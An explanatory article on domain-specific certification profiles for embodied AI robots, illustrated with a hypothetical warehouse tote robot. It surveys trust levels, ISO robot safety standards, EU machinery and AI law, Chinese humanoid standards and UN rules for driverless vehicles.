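# Domain-specific certification profiles for embodied AI

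## What is a certification profile for a robot?

A certification profile is the set of requirements a robot must meet before an approving body accepts it for one domain of use, meaning one kind of work in one kind of place. It covers what the robot may do there, how well and how safely it must do it, what must protect people when it fails, how much evidence its maker must provide, and when the approval expires. Certification profiles apply to embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine. This includes driverless cars and drones, but the rules for robots are the least settled.

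A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or test methods. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. In certification, a body that is usually independent of the maker examines a product and confirms in writing that it meets stated requirements. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. It never reaches zero, so whoever writes a profile has to decide how much is acceptable, and for whom.

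### Learned policies

Engineers program a conventional industrial robot step by step: move to this point, close the gripper, lift, turn, release. The arm repeats the sequence all day. If a box sits ten centimetres out of place, the gripper closes on air or a sensor halts the line. An assessor can read the whole program and watch nearly every motion the arm will make, and a fence usually keeps people out of reach. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel of automotive and robotics engineers, calls this automation and reserves the term autonomy for machines that make decisions depending on context, in surroundings that nobody has arranged for them.

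A learned policy is a trained model, without hand-written rules, that turns sensor data and instructions into robot actions. Developers typically collect many recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the recorded actions. The type that has drawn the most attention is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a sentence such as "put the blue box on the conveyor" and produces the next small movement of the joints and gripper. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper on the risks of such systems, explains that the model treats control as predicting the next token. Tokens are small units of text or image, which chatbots also use, and here some of them stand for movements. After the robot moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats.

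This lets one robot handle a crooked box, an unfamiliar box or a new instruction without a new program, but it also means that nobody can list the robot's behaviour in advance. If ten things about a scene can vary, from the lighting to the wording of the order, and each has five possible settings, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Pairwise testing cuts the number to a few dozen by requiring only that any two settings occur together in at least one test, but it can miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once. *OGAM* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language-action models, uses pairwise testing to choose its instructions and still concludes that no finite set of tests can cover everything people will ask of a robot in use. Reading the model does not help much either, because no line in it corresponds to "stop if a person is near".

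Perlo and colleagues conclude that, for robots in changing real-world settings, statistical evidence is replacing the classical safety tests that an assessor could repeat and eventually exhaust. An approval then has to rest on a sample of the robot's behaviour, so it makes sense to limit the conditions under which anyone relies on that sample and to add protection that works even when the model is wrong.

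### The July 2026 proposal

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Xspark AI and four universities in China, put the idea of domain-specific profiles into its present form. It defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success", meaning that the robot reliably completes its intended tasks under the variation it will actually meet, while risk stays within acceptable bounds. The robot must be both successful and safe, and doing well on one does not make up for failing the other. A high average success rate can hide rare and severe failures, while a robot that refuses every doubtful order is safe but useless. The survey therefore counts a task as a safe success only when the robot completes it without an unacceptable violation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, similarly notes that a high success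 rate does not show that the robot kept to every constraint on a given run.

Each claim in a certification profile applies only to a particular system configuration, range of tasks, robot body, environment, authority structure and set of evidence. A profile therefore does not certify a robot as trustworthy in general.

In an invented example with illustrative figures, a two-legged robot moves totes, the open plastic boxes used in warehouses, from shelves to a conveyor. The totes weigh up to 15 kg. The robot works in a marked zone that trained workers may enter, and it makes 60 moves an hour for 16 hours a day, or 960 moves a day. A claim about this robot would specify the version of the learned policy, the hardware and gripper, the totes and their weight limit, and the zone and who may enter it. It would also specify who may give the robot orders, stop it and restart it (the authority structure),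 and the supporting tests and records. If the operator fits a different gripper, the claim no longer automatically covers the robot, even if the new gripper is better.

Yang and colleagues then grade how strong such a claim is, on six levels.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0, none | No claim. A demonstration may impress while resets, remote control or failures go unreported |
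| T1, constrained | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within hard limits on position, speed and force, under continuous human supervision |
| T2, partial | Selected skills under monitoring, with timely human help as part of the safety plan |
| T3, conditional | A complete task, from perception to recovery, inside a validated boundary. The robot must detect in time that it should stop or ask for help |
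| T4, high | Several tasks in a validated domain, including a defined set of foreseeable failures that the robot handles without an immediate human response |
| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change, because a governed process keeps checking it |

The T levels grade how well someone has justified trust in a machine, whereas the similarly numbered L0 to L5 levels of driving automation classify who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong. A robot with a very general model can therefore be at T1 because its monitoring is poor, while an industrial machine with a narrow job and years of evidence might reach T4. The survey's example of T3 is a warehouse robot that picks and places specified objects within validated workspaces and payloads, so the maker of the invented tote robot would be aiming for roughly T3.

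An assessor arrives at a level by looking at five dimensions:

- capability adequacy, which is whether the robot does the job well enough;
- safety and residual risk;
- system assurance, meaning dependable sensors, computing, control, hardware protection and fallback;
- the sufficiency of the evidence;
- governance during deployment, which takes in monitoring, human intervention, incident response and the control of changes.

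The least adequately supported safety-critical dimension caps the robot's level. If the tote robot has T4-quality task performance but its operator's arrangements for handling software updates would only support T2, the robot is at T2. Using the minimum, rather than the average that many scoring systems use, seems right for safety, because excellent grasping does not protect a worker whom the robot fails to detect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in digital and physical settings, supports looking at dimensions separately. It describes one laboratory system that plans new experiments but needs a person to move the samples, and another that runs an instrument around the clock on a fixed protocol. It argues that no single autonomy level captures what either system needs for safe deployment.

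But an assessor can take a minimum only after establishing that governance is at T2 and not T3, and the survey contains no numbers for doing so. Yang and colleagues call the hierarchy "analytical rather than a certification scheme" and leave the thresholds, the acceptable residual risk, the required evidence and the independent assessment to standards written for each domain. These standards are the profiles, and each should define six things. For the tote robot, each of the six raises questions that cannot be answered from the T levels.

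1. **The boundary of the task and the operating domain.** Totes up to 15 kg are inside it. A leaking tote or a wet floor may not be.
2. **Numerical thresholds for capability and safety.** Of 960 moves a day, how many may fail, and how many may put someone in danger?
3. **Compulsory safeguards and fallback functions.** A two-legged robot that loses power to its joints falls over, so a plain emergency stop can itself drop a heavy load on somebody.
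4. **Test scenarios and the strength of the evidence.** A week of clean running in an empty aisle is evidence of something, but of what?
5. **Duties to monitor, intervene and report incidents.** Someone has to be watching for near misses, and to have the authority to halt the robot when they see one.
6. **Conditions for reassessment, downgrade, suspension or renewal.** If the maker updates the model on Tuesday night, does the approval still hold on Wednesday morning?

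The last two items distinguish a profile from a one-time product test. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey of embodied AI safety, reaches the same view without relying on the T levels. It argues that certification before deployment cannot be enough on its own for machines whose surroundings are open, only partly observed and may change.

### One robot in three places

A single pass mark for all robots would not work, though it would be much simpler. To see why, we can imagine the hypothetical tote robot in an empty fenced cell, then in its shared warehouse zone, then in a family home. We will assume, only for the arithmetic, that it drops one tote in every thousand moves.

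In the cell, at 960 moves a day, the robot drops about one tote a day, with nobody inside the fence. A drop there breaks a tote and loses some time, and the owner can decide whether to accept that. In the warehouse the robot still drops about one tote a day, but if a worker is within reach 2% of the time, a tote lands near someone roughly once every 50 days. In the home the robot might make only 20 moves a day, so it also drops something once every 50 days, but the house is small and someone is nearly always close by. The drop rate per move is the same in all three places. A pass mark that accepted this rate would be too lenient for the home, while one strict enough for the home would keep a useful machine out of the cell. A falling 15 kg box can break a foot in any of these settings, but they differ in how often someone is close enough to be hit and whether that person is a worker in safety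 boots or a two-year-old.

A universal threshold for harm, such as a maximum number of injuries per million hours, would be better than one for drops and would remove part of the problem. But somebody would still have to work out which drop rate, walking speed and stopping distance satisfy it in each place, which is most of the work of writing a profile. A single figure for harm would probably not be accepted everywhere either, because the warehouse worker has had training and has some say over the job, while the child has neither. Yang and colleagues do not assume that domains share a common level of acceptable residual risk. They give the example of a skill that developers have validated in an empty workspace, which the robot may have to perform more slowly once a person is near. Labels such as "indoor operation" are too broad for their purposes, because all three of these places are indoors.

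Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a draft governance scheme from the private firm Wybe Labs, make the same comparison between a warehouse and a care home. They say the robot's capability is the same in both and only its permission changes. The claim about permission is persuasive, but the claim about capability looks too strong, at least for machines that walk. Li Jingjing (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, a Chinese state television report on the first international standard for testing legged locomotion, notes that a robot that walks well on flat ground may not do so on stairs, slopes or among obstacles. A home has stairs and toys on the floor. Moving the tote robot there changes how much harm a failure does, and very likely how often it fails.

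Perlo and colleagues had already recommended in 2025 that national bodies require embodied AI systems to pass safety evaluations before public use, with categories of requirements based on risk. They argued, for example, that a children's toy and an autonomous limousine should face different tests and thresholds. They also called the lack of certification processes for different kinds of embodied AI a major policy gap, and doubted that the laboratories that now test locks and materials could take on the work. They left the categories to be designed later with technical experts.

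In *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, an article for Communications of the ACM, the computer engineer Shaoshan Liu starts from standards for electric vehicles and proposes four levels of standard for robots, covering components, whole systems, usage scenarios and groups of cooperating robots. Usage scenarios have their own level because the same humanoid might work in a factory or a home. Liu suggests measuring the rate at which a robot completes its tasks in a given scenario. That measure would not be enough for a safety profile, because a robot carrying a tote to a conveyor could shove a worker aside and still complete its task.

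Separate profiles cause problems if each domain has its own tests as well as its own pass marks, because nobody can then compare two robots and makers pay for the same trial repeatedly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, offers a sensible way to divide the work. Testers first measure capability on shared tasks under declared conditions, which gives buyers a profile they can compare with those of other robots. A separate decision, the only step that has to differ between domains, then settles whether that capability is good enough for a particular application.

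### Drafts and standards since July 2026

As of early December 2026, no standards body or regulator appears to have published a complete profile covering all six elements. The draft by Eide and Holt comes closest. Each approval, which they call a "grant", covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site. Three layers of checks precede a grant: a test of the AI model on physical safety scenarios, an independent assessment of the whole robot on eight dimensions, and an authorisation by the site's operator and a named responsible person.

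The scheme's worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It begins under supervision. To earn more autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incident at least as serious as a minor injury or a near miss. At 400 hours, that rate allows one intervention. The robot must also score at least 98% for following a fixed sequence when something goes wrong: secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. A near miss automatically suspends the grant of autonomy, and harm to a vulnerable person revokes it. The example also shows that an average can hide a weak score. The robot's weighted mean is 857, but it gets only a conditional pass because it scores 720 for generalisation (performance on tasks and places outside its training),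 below the minimum of 750.

The draft contains all six elements in some form, so it is a useful model for a finished profile, but it is a much weaker source of numbers. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed proposals that nobody has validated empirically, and they have not yet fully specified how assessors should build or score the test scenarios. Their worked figures are for a care home. For warehouses, they list only types of test scenario, such as order picking and enforcing safety zones. Wybe Labs also wrote both the assessment scheme and the authorisation scheme that the proposal depends on, and Eide and Holt make clear that neither is an adopted standard.

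China has instead published numbers that aren't tied to specific domains. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they call for a success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps a rigid object and 85% for objects that deform or break easily. They also advise that a humanoid should be able to move loads of 15 kg or more and go no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the part on motion control, describes the figures as minimum requirements, which seems the right way to read them. If each move takes one grasp, a tote robot that only just reached 90% would miss 96 grasps a day. A warehouse might or might not tolerate that, and the percentage doesn't show where the missed totes end up. The speed limit, as reported,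 is the same near a trained worker as near a toddler. In the terms of *Physical AI*, these standards supply much of the shared measurement but leave the decision about each application open.

The tote robot faces a more basic gap. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint on European machinery law, reports that no published machine-specific safety standard covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively to stay upright. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government guideline, open for comment until 23 September, that sets a target date of 2028. The guideline calls for a common method of grading what humanoids can do, and for requirements on how they operate and adapt in structured and semi-structured industrial environments, which would include the tote robot's warehouse.

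## What do today's robot standards and laws require?

Laws on machine safety usually state broad duties, such as protecting people from moving parts, and leave the engineering detail to standards. In the European Union, a standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other evidence that the machine is safe. A robot that no harmonised standard covers can therefore still be lawful, but its maker lacks the easiest way to prove it. The invented tote robot, which carries an illustrative 15 kg load and works in a zone for trained workers, is in this position.

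### Industrial arms and service robots

ISO 10218, published by the International Organization for Standardization, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with a gripper, sensors and fences to do a particular job. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report, and replaced the 2011 edition.

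The new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", so that the safety claim covers the arm together with its tool, load, task and surroundings. Manufacturers had used the old term for light, rounded arms that stop quickly on contact. Such an arm is unsafe if it is holding a knife, but the term could easily lead a buyer to conclude that it was safe for any shared work. The new edition also includes the limits on contact force from ISO/TS 15066, which used to be a separate document.

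Assessing a robot by its application is already much of the thinking behind a certification profile. A tote robot that brushes against a worker poses a different hazard when it is carrying 15 kg at chest height than when it is empty-handed, and an assessor who works by application has to look at both cases. But ISO 10218 deals with harm to people and sets no minimum success rate for the robot's task. It leaves out service, consumer, medical and military robots, and also the risks of a robot that moves around, as noted in a proposal for a new standard on balancing robots on the website of the British standards body BSI.

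Service robots, which work for people or businesses outside industry, have their own standard, ISO 13482. The 2014 edition still applies while ISO finishes its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. Fourteen months later the replacement was still unpublished, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French summary of a compliance guide for buyers.

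The replacement excludes industrial and medical uses. The version that ISO put to a vote in 2024 also excludes toys, flying and waterborne robots, robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, military and law-enforcement robots, driverless industrial trucks, self-driving cargo carriers, and the cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. A robot with several intended uses is in scope if any one of them is. The tote robot's warehouse job alone would not put it in scope, but ISO 13482 would probably apply if its maker also offered it to supermarkets for restocking shelves during opening hours.

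The 2024 draft covers much of what a walking robot in a warehouse needs. It has separate clauses on power failure, instability while carrying loads, instability in a collision, and autonomous decisions and actions. For most hazards, the maker first tries to design the hazard out, then adds safeguards, then informs the user about any remaining risk, and finally verifies that the measures work. Further clauses deal with stopping, speed, force and the limits of the space in which the robot may operate. A profile could use this structure almost unchanged for its safeguards, but its capability thresholds would have to come from elsewhere because the draft deals mainly with the safety of people.

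### Robots that fall when the power fails

Most robot standards assume that a robot will stay in place when someone cuts the power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by Prather and colleagues at the standards body IEEE, makes this its main criticism. It reports an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg, based on data from more than 160 humanoid models. An arm bolted to the floor can hurt only someone within its reach, and makers can limit the force of contact, but a humanoid can also fall on someone it was not touching. The study calls stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deployment.

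ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. The standard treats an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. The tote robot fits this description well.

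The draft excludes robots that a person steers continuously, robots that people ride or wear, road vehicles, floor cleaners, and any robot in a non-industrial setting. It also excludes certain hazards, including those of freezer applications, explosive atmospheres, and loads such as acids or molten metal. Some of these exclusions matter even inside a warehouse, because the finished standard would cover a robot moving ordinary totes but not the hazards of a frozen-food aisle or a tote of drain cleaner. Part 1 also covers only the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration, meaning how the robot fits into a particular job and site.

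In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft out for consultation (stage 30.20 in ISO's numbering). European bodies are also taking it up, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* records a German project that began in March 2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique found no announced publication date. The draft must still pass a wider vote and final approval. ISO 13482 entered that wider vote in August 2024 and was still unpublished 25 months later, so at a similar pace ISO 25785-1 would be published in late 2028 at the earliest.

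No related standard covers actively balanced robots while ISO 25785-1 is being developed. According to the proposal on BSI's site, ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO's working draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes them, because ISO 25785-1 is supposed to cover them, and ISO 25874, the draft on requirements common to all robots, is at an even earlier stage. Balancing robots are already working in industrial facilities, according to the same proposal.

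Standards for measuring how well legged robots walk have advanced faster than standards for how safe they must be. ISO 18646-5, issued in July 2026, gives performance criteria and test methods for the locomotion of legged service robots. Prather and colleagues had proposed that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. This is sensible if the three progress at the same pace, but without a safety threshold, an assessor cannot use a walking test to decide whether to let the robot near people.

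### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, whether or not these standards are ready. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers nearly any assembly of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part. Manufacturers must assess each machine against essential health and safety requirements, taking account of its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

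The EU Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines specially designed for military or police use, research machinery for temporary laboratory use, or road vehicles that have their own approval law. It also exempts household appliances for domestic use where EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The regulation clearly covers warehouse robots. The maker of a humanoid that washes dishes would have to work out whether the robot counts as a household appliance.

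For most machinery, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. The exceptions are in Annex I, and Part A of that annex makes assessment by a third party, a notified body, compulsory. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists six categories in Part A. Four are old-fashioned mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts and tools that fire fixings with an explosive cartridge. The other two concern machine learning:

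- safety components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches";
- machinery with embedded systems of the same kind, where nobody has sold those systems separately, and then only in respect of those systems.

A notified body examining a robot under the second entry would therefore assess the learned safety system and could ignore how well the robot picks up totes. The Part A check covers one kind of component, so it is much narrower than approving a whole robot for a domain.

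The Commission can add a category to Part A only if it finds a serious inherent risk, judged by the likelihood and severity of harm. At least one further condition must also hold, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risk. Two-legged industrial robots seem to meet both of these further conditions today. If the Commission also found the risk serious enough, it could require independent assessment of all such robots, whatever software they run, until ISO 25785-1 or a similar standard exists.

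### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation has 38 definitions, but none for "self-evolving". Most makers train a model, fix its internal numbers and ship it, so the robot runs a frozen model that doesn't learn on the job. Suppose the tote robot uses a frozen neural network to detect workers and stop before hitting them. The network ensures a safety function and comes from machine learning, so whether the maker needs a notified body depends on whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving".

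On a narrow reading, the network is exempt because its behaviour does not change after sale. This is the more natural reading, because if every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". There is also a practical argument for it, since an assessor can test the exact version that customers will receive, whereas a model that keeps learning may change after the test.

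The broad reading relies on the purpose of the rule. A frozen network's behaviour also evolved through training, without a programmer writing it, and freezing the network does not make it easier to inspect. The law puts a category in Part A because standards are missing and methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and these reasons apply nearly as well to a frozen detector as to one that learns in use. A narrow reading would also let a maker avoid independent assessment by freezing the model, which would leave the hardest part of the safety question unresolved.

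Regularly updated systems are hard to classify as either frozen or self-evolving. A maker might collect images from its whole fleet, retrain the detector every month and send out a new frozen version. The detector stays the same between updates, but the robot's behaviour changes a good deal over a year. The regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, which gives some support to treating the series of versions as one evolving system. But engineers choose the data and release each version, so it is hard to call the system "self-evolving".

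The narrow reading is closer to the rule's wording, but the reasons for the rule better support the broad one. A maker who relies on the narrow reading takes a legal risk, and notified bodies in different countries could interpret the rule differently. A certification profile could avoid this dispute by requiring independent assessment of every learned component that ensures a safety function, whether or not its parameters are frozen.

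This question may not arise for many robots, because their learned policy performs no safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. In a common design, the learned policy decides how to grasp and where to walk, while a conventional laser scanner and a simple, separate controller slow or stop the robot when someone comes close. They do this even if the policy fails to respond to a worker. The policy therefore performs no safety function, and Part A does not apply to it, however it learned.

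This gives makers a good incentive to put protection into parts that an assessor can check, but some of the ways a policy can hurt people get no independent review. For example, a policy might set a tote half off the edge of the conveyor, and the scanner cannot stop the tote from slipping off a few seconds later and landing on someone's foot.

This separation is even harder for legged robots. If the scanner cuts the power, the tote robot falls over, so a safe stop depends on a controller that keeps it upright or lowers it gently. Many walking robots now use learned balance controllers. If such a controller prevents a heavy robot from falling on a worker during an emergency stop, it seems to be part of a protective measure, and the robot's maker would then face the frozen-model question after all.

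### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex I lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under Section B, and the product law itself must include corresponding requirements. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

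The reason was overlap between conformity assessments. The maker of a vision system that detects people, for example, could have needed one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French body on occupational risks. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from Germany's commission for occupational safety in standardisation.

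The requirements for high-risk AI are supposed to return through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a power in the main law. These acts must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation and apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The last three would supply part of what a certification profile needs once a robot is at work, and robot standards contain little on them.

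Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general requirements apply without these AI-specific additions. This gap could last about 18 months from January 2027. During it, makers can gain a presumption of conformity by using harmonised standards under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that there are no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation yet. It says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, and that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. That seems fair, since nobody can yet tell whether the acts will be as demanding as the rules they replace.

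The meaning of "self-evolving" matters more to makers than it did before the Omnibus, because it can also determine whether the new duties on logs, monitoring and incident reports apply. The delegated acts concern only high-risk AI systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the machine requires third-party assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a frozen person detector does not trigger third-party assessment under Part A. Unless something else about the machine does, the detector is not high-risk, and its maker avoids the new duties as well.

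The amended AI Act also defines "safety component" differently from the Machinery Regulation. Its definition covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if the component has no protective function. A learned policy that could drop a tote on someone might qualify, but software that only optimises routes would not if its failure posed no danger. A qualifying policy would still not be high-risk if the machine needed no third-party assessment. The Omnibus helps makers collect evidence by letting member states set up schemes for real-world testing of high-risk AI in machinery.

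### China's standards for humanoids

China is quickly writing standards for humanoid robots as a class. In August 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline that sets a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028 and proposes unique identifiers for robots and assessments of their social impact, Xinhua reports. The ministry wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. It is also pushing deployment. In June it launched an initiative to bring humanoids into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with capacity for deployment on the scale of 10,000 robots.

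The State Administration for Market Regulation approved China's first six national standards for humanoid robots in autumn 2026. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the perception standard as recommended, so it does not bind makers by itself. Robot makers such as Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics helped write it.

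Besides the grasping rates and the speed limit near people, Beijing Daily reports several technical minimums. A humanoid must update its readings of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. It must also reach a stable speed of at least one metre per second on flat ground without a load. E Lei of the Beijing drafting centre explains that below 200 updates a second a humanoid can barely move. That figure therefore tests whether the robot works, but gives an assessor little help in deciding whether the robot is safe beside a worker. The simulation standard may be more useful for certification profiles, because it lets different companies run the same virtual scenes under the same rules.

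On 2 December 2026 the ministry invited public comment, from 3 to 9 December, on plans for nine mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. The ethics standard, which drew the most attention, would require a humanoid to make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and to have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode. It would ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require a user's confirmation before intimate contact. It would also set rules for private data, including its permanent destruction when the owner scraps the robot. The ministry has in mind home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, so most of these requirements would hardly affect a robot that moves totes.

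The other eight plans may matter more in a warehouse. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists plans on mechanical and electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and management of the whole machine. The ethics plan would also give each robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. Together with data recording, the identifier could support accident reporting too. But these are only plans to write standards, and a week of comments on them is an early step toward a finished requirement. If they go ahead, China will have mandatory safety rules for humanoids as a class, while performance figures such as those for perception remain recommendations.

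### Voluntary standards in the United States

The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards for robot safety. Its standards bodies have adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, maintains a separate series, R15.08, for industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that A3 completed the series in September with a third part, which covers the duties of companies that use the robots day to day. This part is useful for a certification profile because much of what goes wrong with a robot depends on its operator. Calling the standards voluntary is a little misleading, because American employers have a legal duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards.

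Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, has put the industry's case to policymakers in six recommendations, summarised by Le Fil Robotique. Agility makes Digit, a humanoid robot used by customers including the logistics company GXO. Johnson favours voluntary, industry-led standards and safety frameworks over binding regulation, and wants them to build on work already under way at ISO, ASTM and the US standards institute NIST. A good argument for this is that a regulator who wrote a binding rule today on how a two-legged robot must stop would have to pick a method before engineers had settled on one, and could lock in a poor choice.

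Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary standards, because the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years and committees drawn largely from industry have yet to finish a standard for machines that are already at work. Le Fil Robotique observes that Agility also has a commercial interest in shaping the rules before governments set them. A voluntary standard can describe good safeguards and tests, but it cannot oblige a maker to report an accident to an authority or to stop selling a robot. A profile that depended on voluntary standards alone would need contracts, insurers or an independent certifier to impose those obligations.

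### The six elements in the existing texts

The maker of the tote robot could assemble much of a profile from these texts. They would be most useful for safeguards and least useful for defining the conditions that should end an approval.

| Element of a profile | ISO 10218 and US standards | ISO 13482 and ISO 25785-1 drafts | EU machinery law | Chinese standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and operating domain | Industrial use, considered by application | Service use in one, workplaces closed to the public in the other | Intended use and foreseeable misuse, as the maker defines them | Humanoids as a class; requirements for industrial settings planned |
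| Capability and safety thresholds | Contact-force limits, no task success rates | Safety requirements, no general task success rates | Broad safety requirements, no task success rates | Grasping rates, walking speeds and a speed limit near people |
| Safeguards and fallback functions | Well developed for fixed arms, missing for balancing robots | Stopping, speed, force and stability in ISO 13482; balancing industrial robots in ISO 25785-1 | Binding in general terms, with detail left to standards | Mandatory mechanical and electrical safety standards planned |
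| Test scenarios and evidence | Checks on safety measures, no sample size for learned behaviour | Verification hazard by hazard in ISO 13482 | Third-party assessment for some learned safety functions | Shared simulation tests |
| Monitoring, intervention and incident reports | Users' duties in R15.08 | Mainly information for users in ISO 13482 | Logs, monitoring and incident reports for high-risk AI due by August 2028 | Data recording and traceable identifiers planned |
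| Reassessment, suspension and renewal | No conditions for ending an approval | No conditions for ending an approval | Rules on certificates and substantial modification, not specific to a domain | No domain-specific conditions announced |

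## How are driverless vehicles approved for a bounded use?

Of the systems that already have rules on every element of a profile, driverless vehicles are the most similar to the tote robot. Many run on learned models, and they are heavy enough to kill people who never agreed to the risk. The rules apply to an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving within a stated operating domain. Some of these systems signal a person to take over when they reach the edge of that domain, while others operate with no person available to do so.

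On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, both on driverless vehicles. The European Union's own regulation, which dates from 2022, puts more weight on listed uses and fixed numbers than the UN texts do.

### Two UN texts and their legal status

The two UN texts share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Authorities there must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Members recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GTR No. 26 serves as a template under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to the *Notice and Request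 for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each member should begin its national process for adopting all or part of the text. A member that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

Neither text binds a manufacturer yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but Regulation 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

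Countries are using the GTR at different speeds. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. China's delegate had described the national rule as the GTR draft with more detailed provisions. The United States is only updating voluntary guidance, and its regulator is taking comments on the topics until 31 July 2027. Canada should revise its standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

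### From declared domain to approval

The manufacturer first declares the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions for which it designed the system. The system is then judged within those limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, argues that manufacturers have a strong incentive to define the domain precisely because a loose definition leaves them with more to validate. That is probably true before approval, but afterwards manufacturers may want to expand the domain because each additional street can bring in revenue. The Alliance also found the January 2026 draft unclear about how a manufacturer may change the domain after certifying the vehicle.

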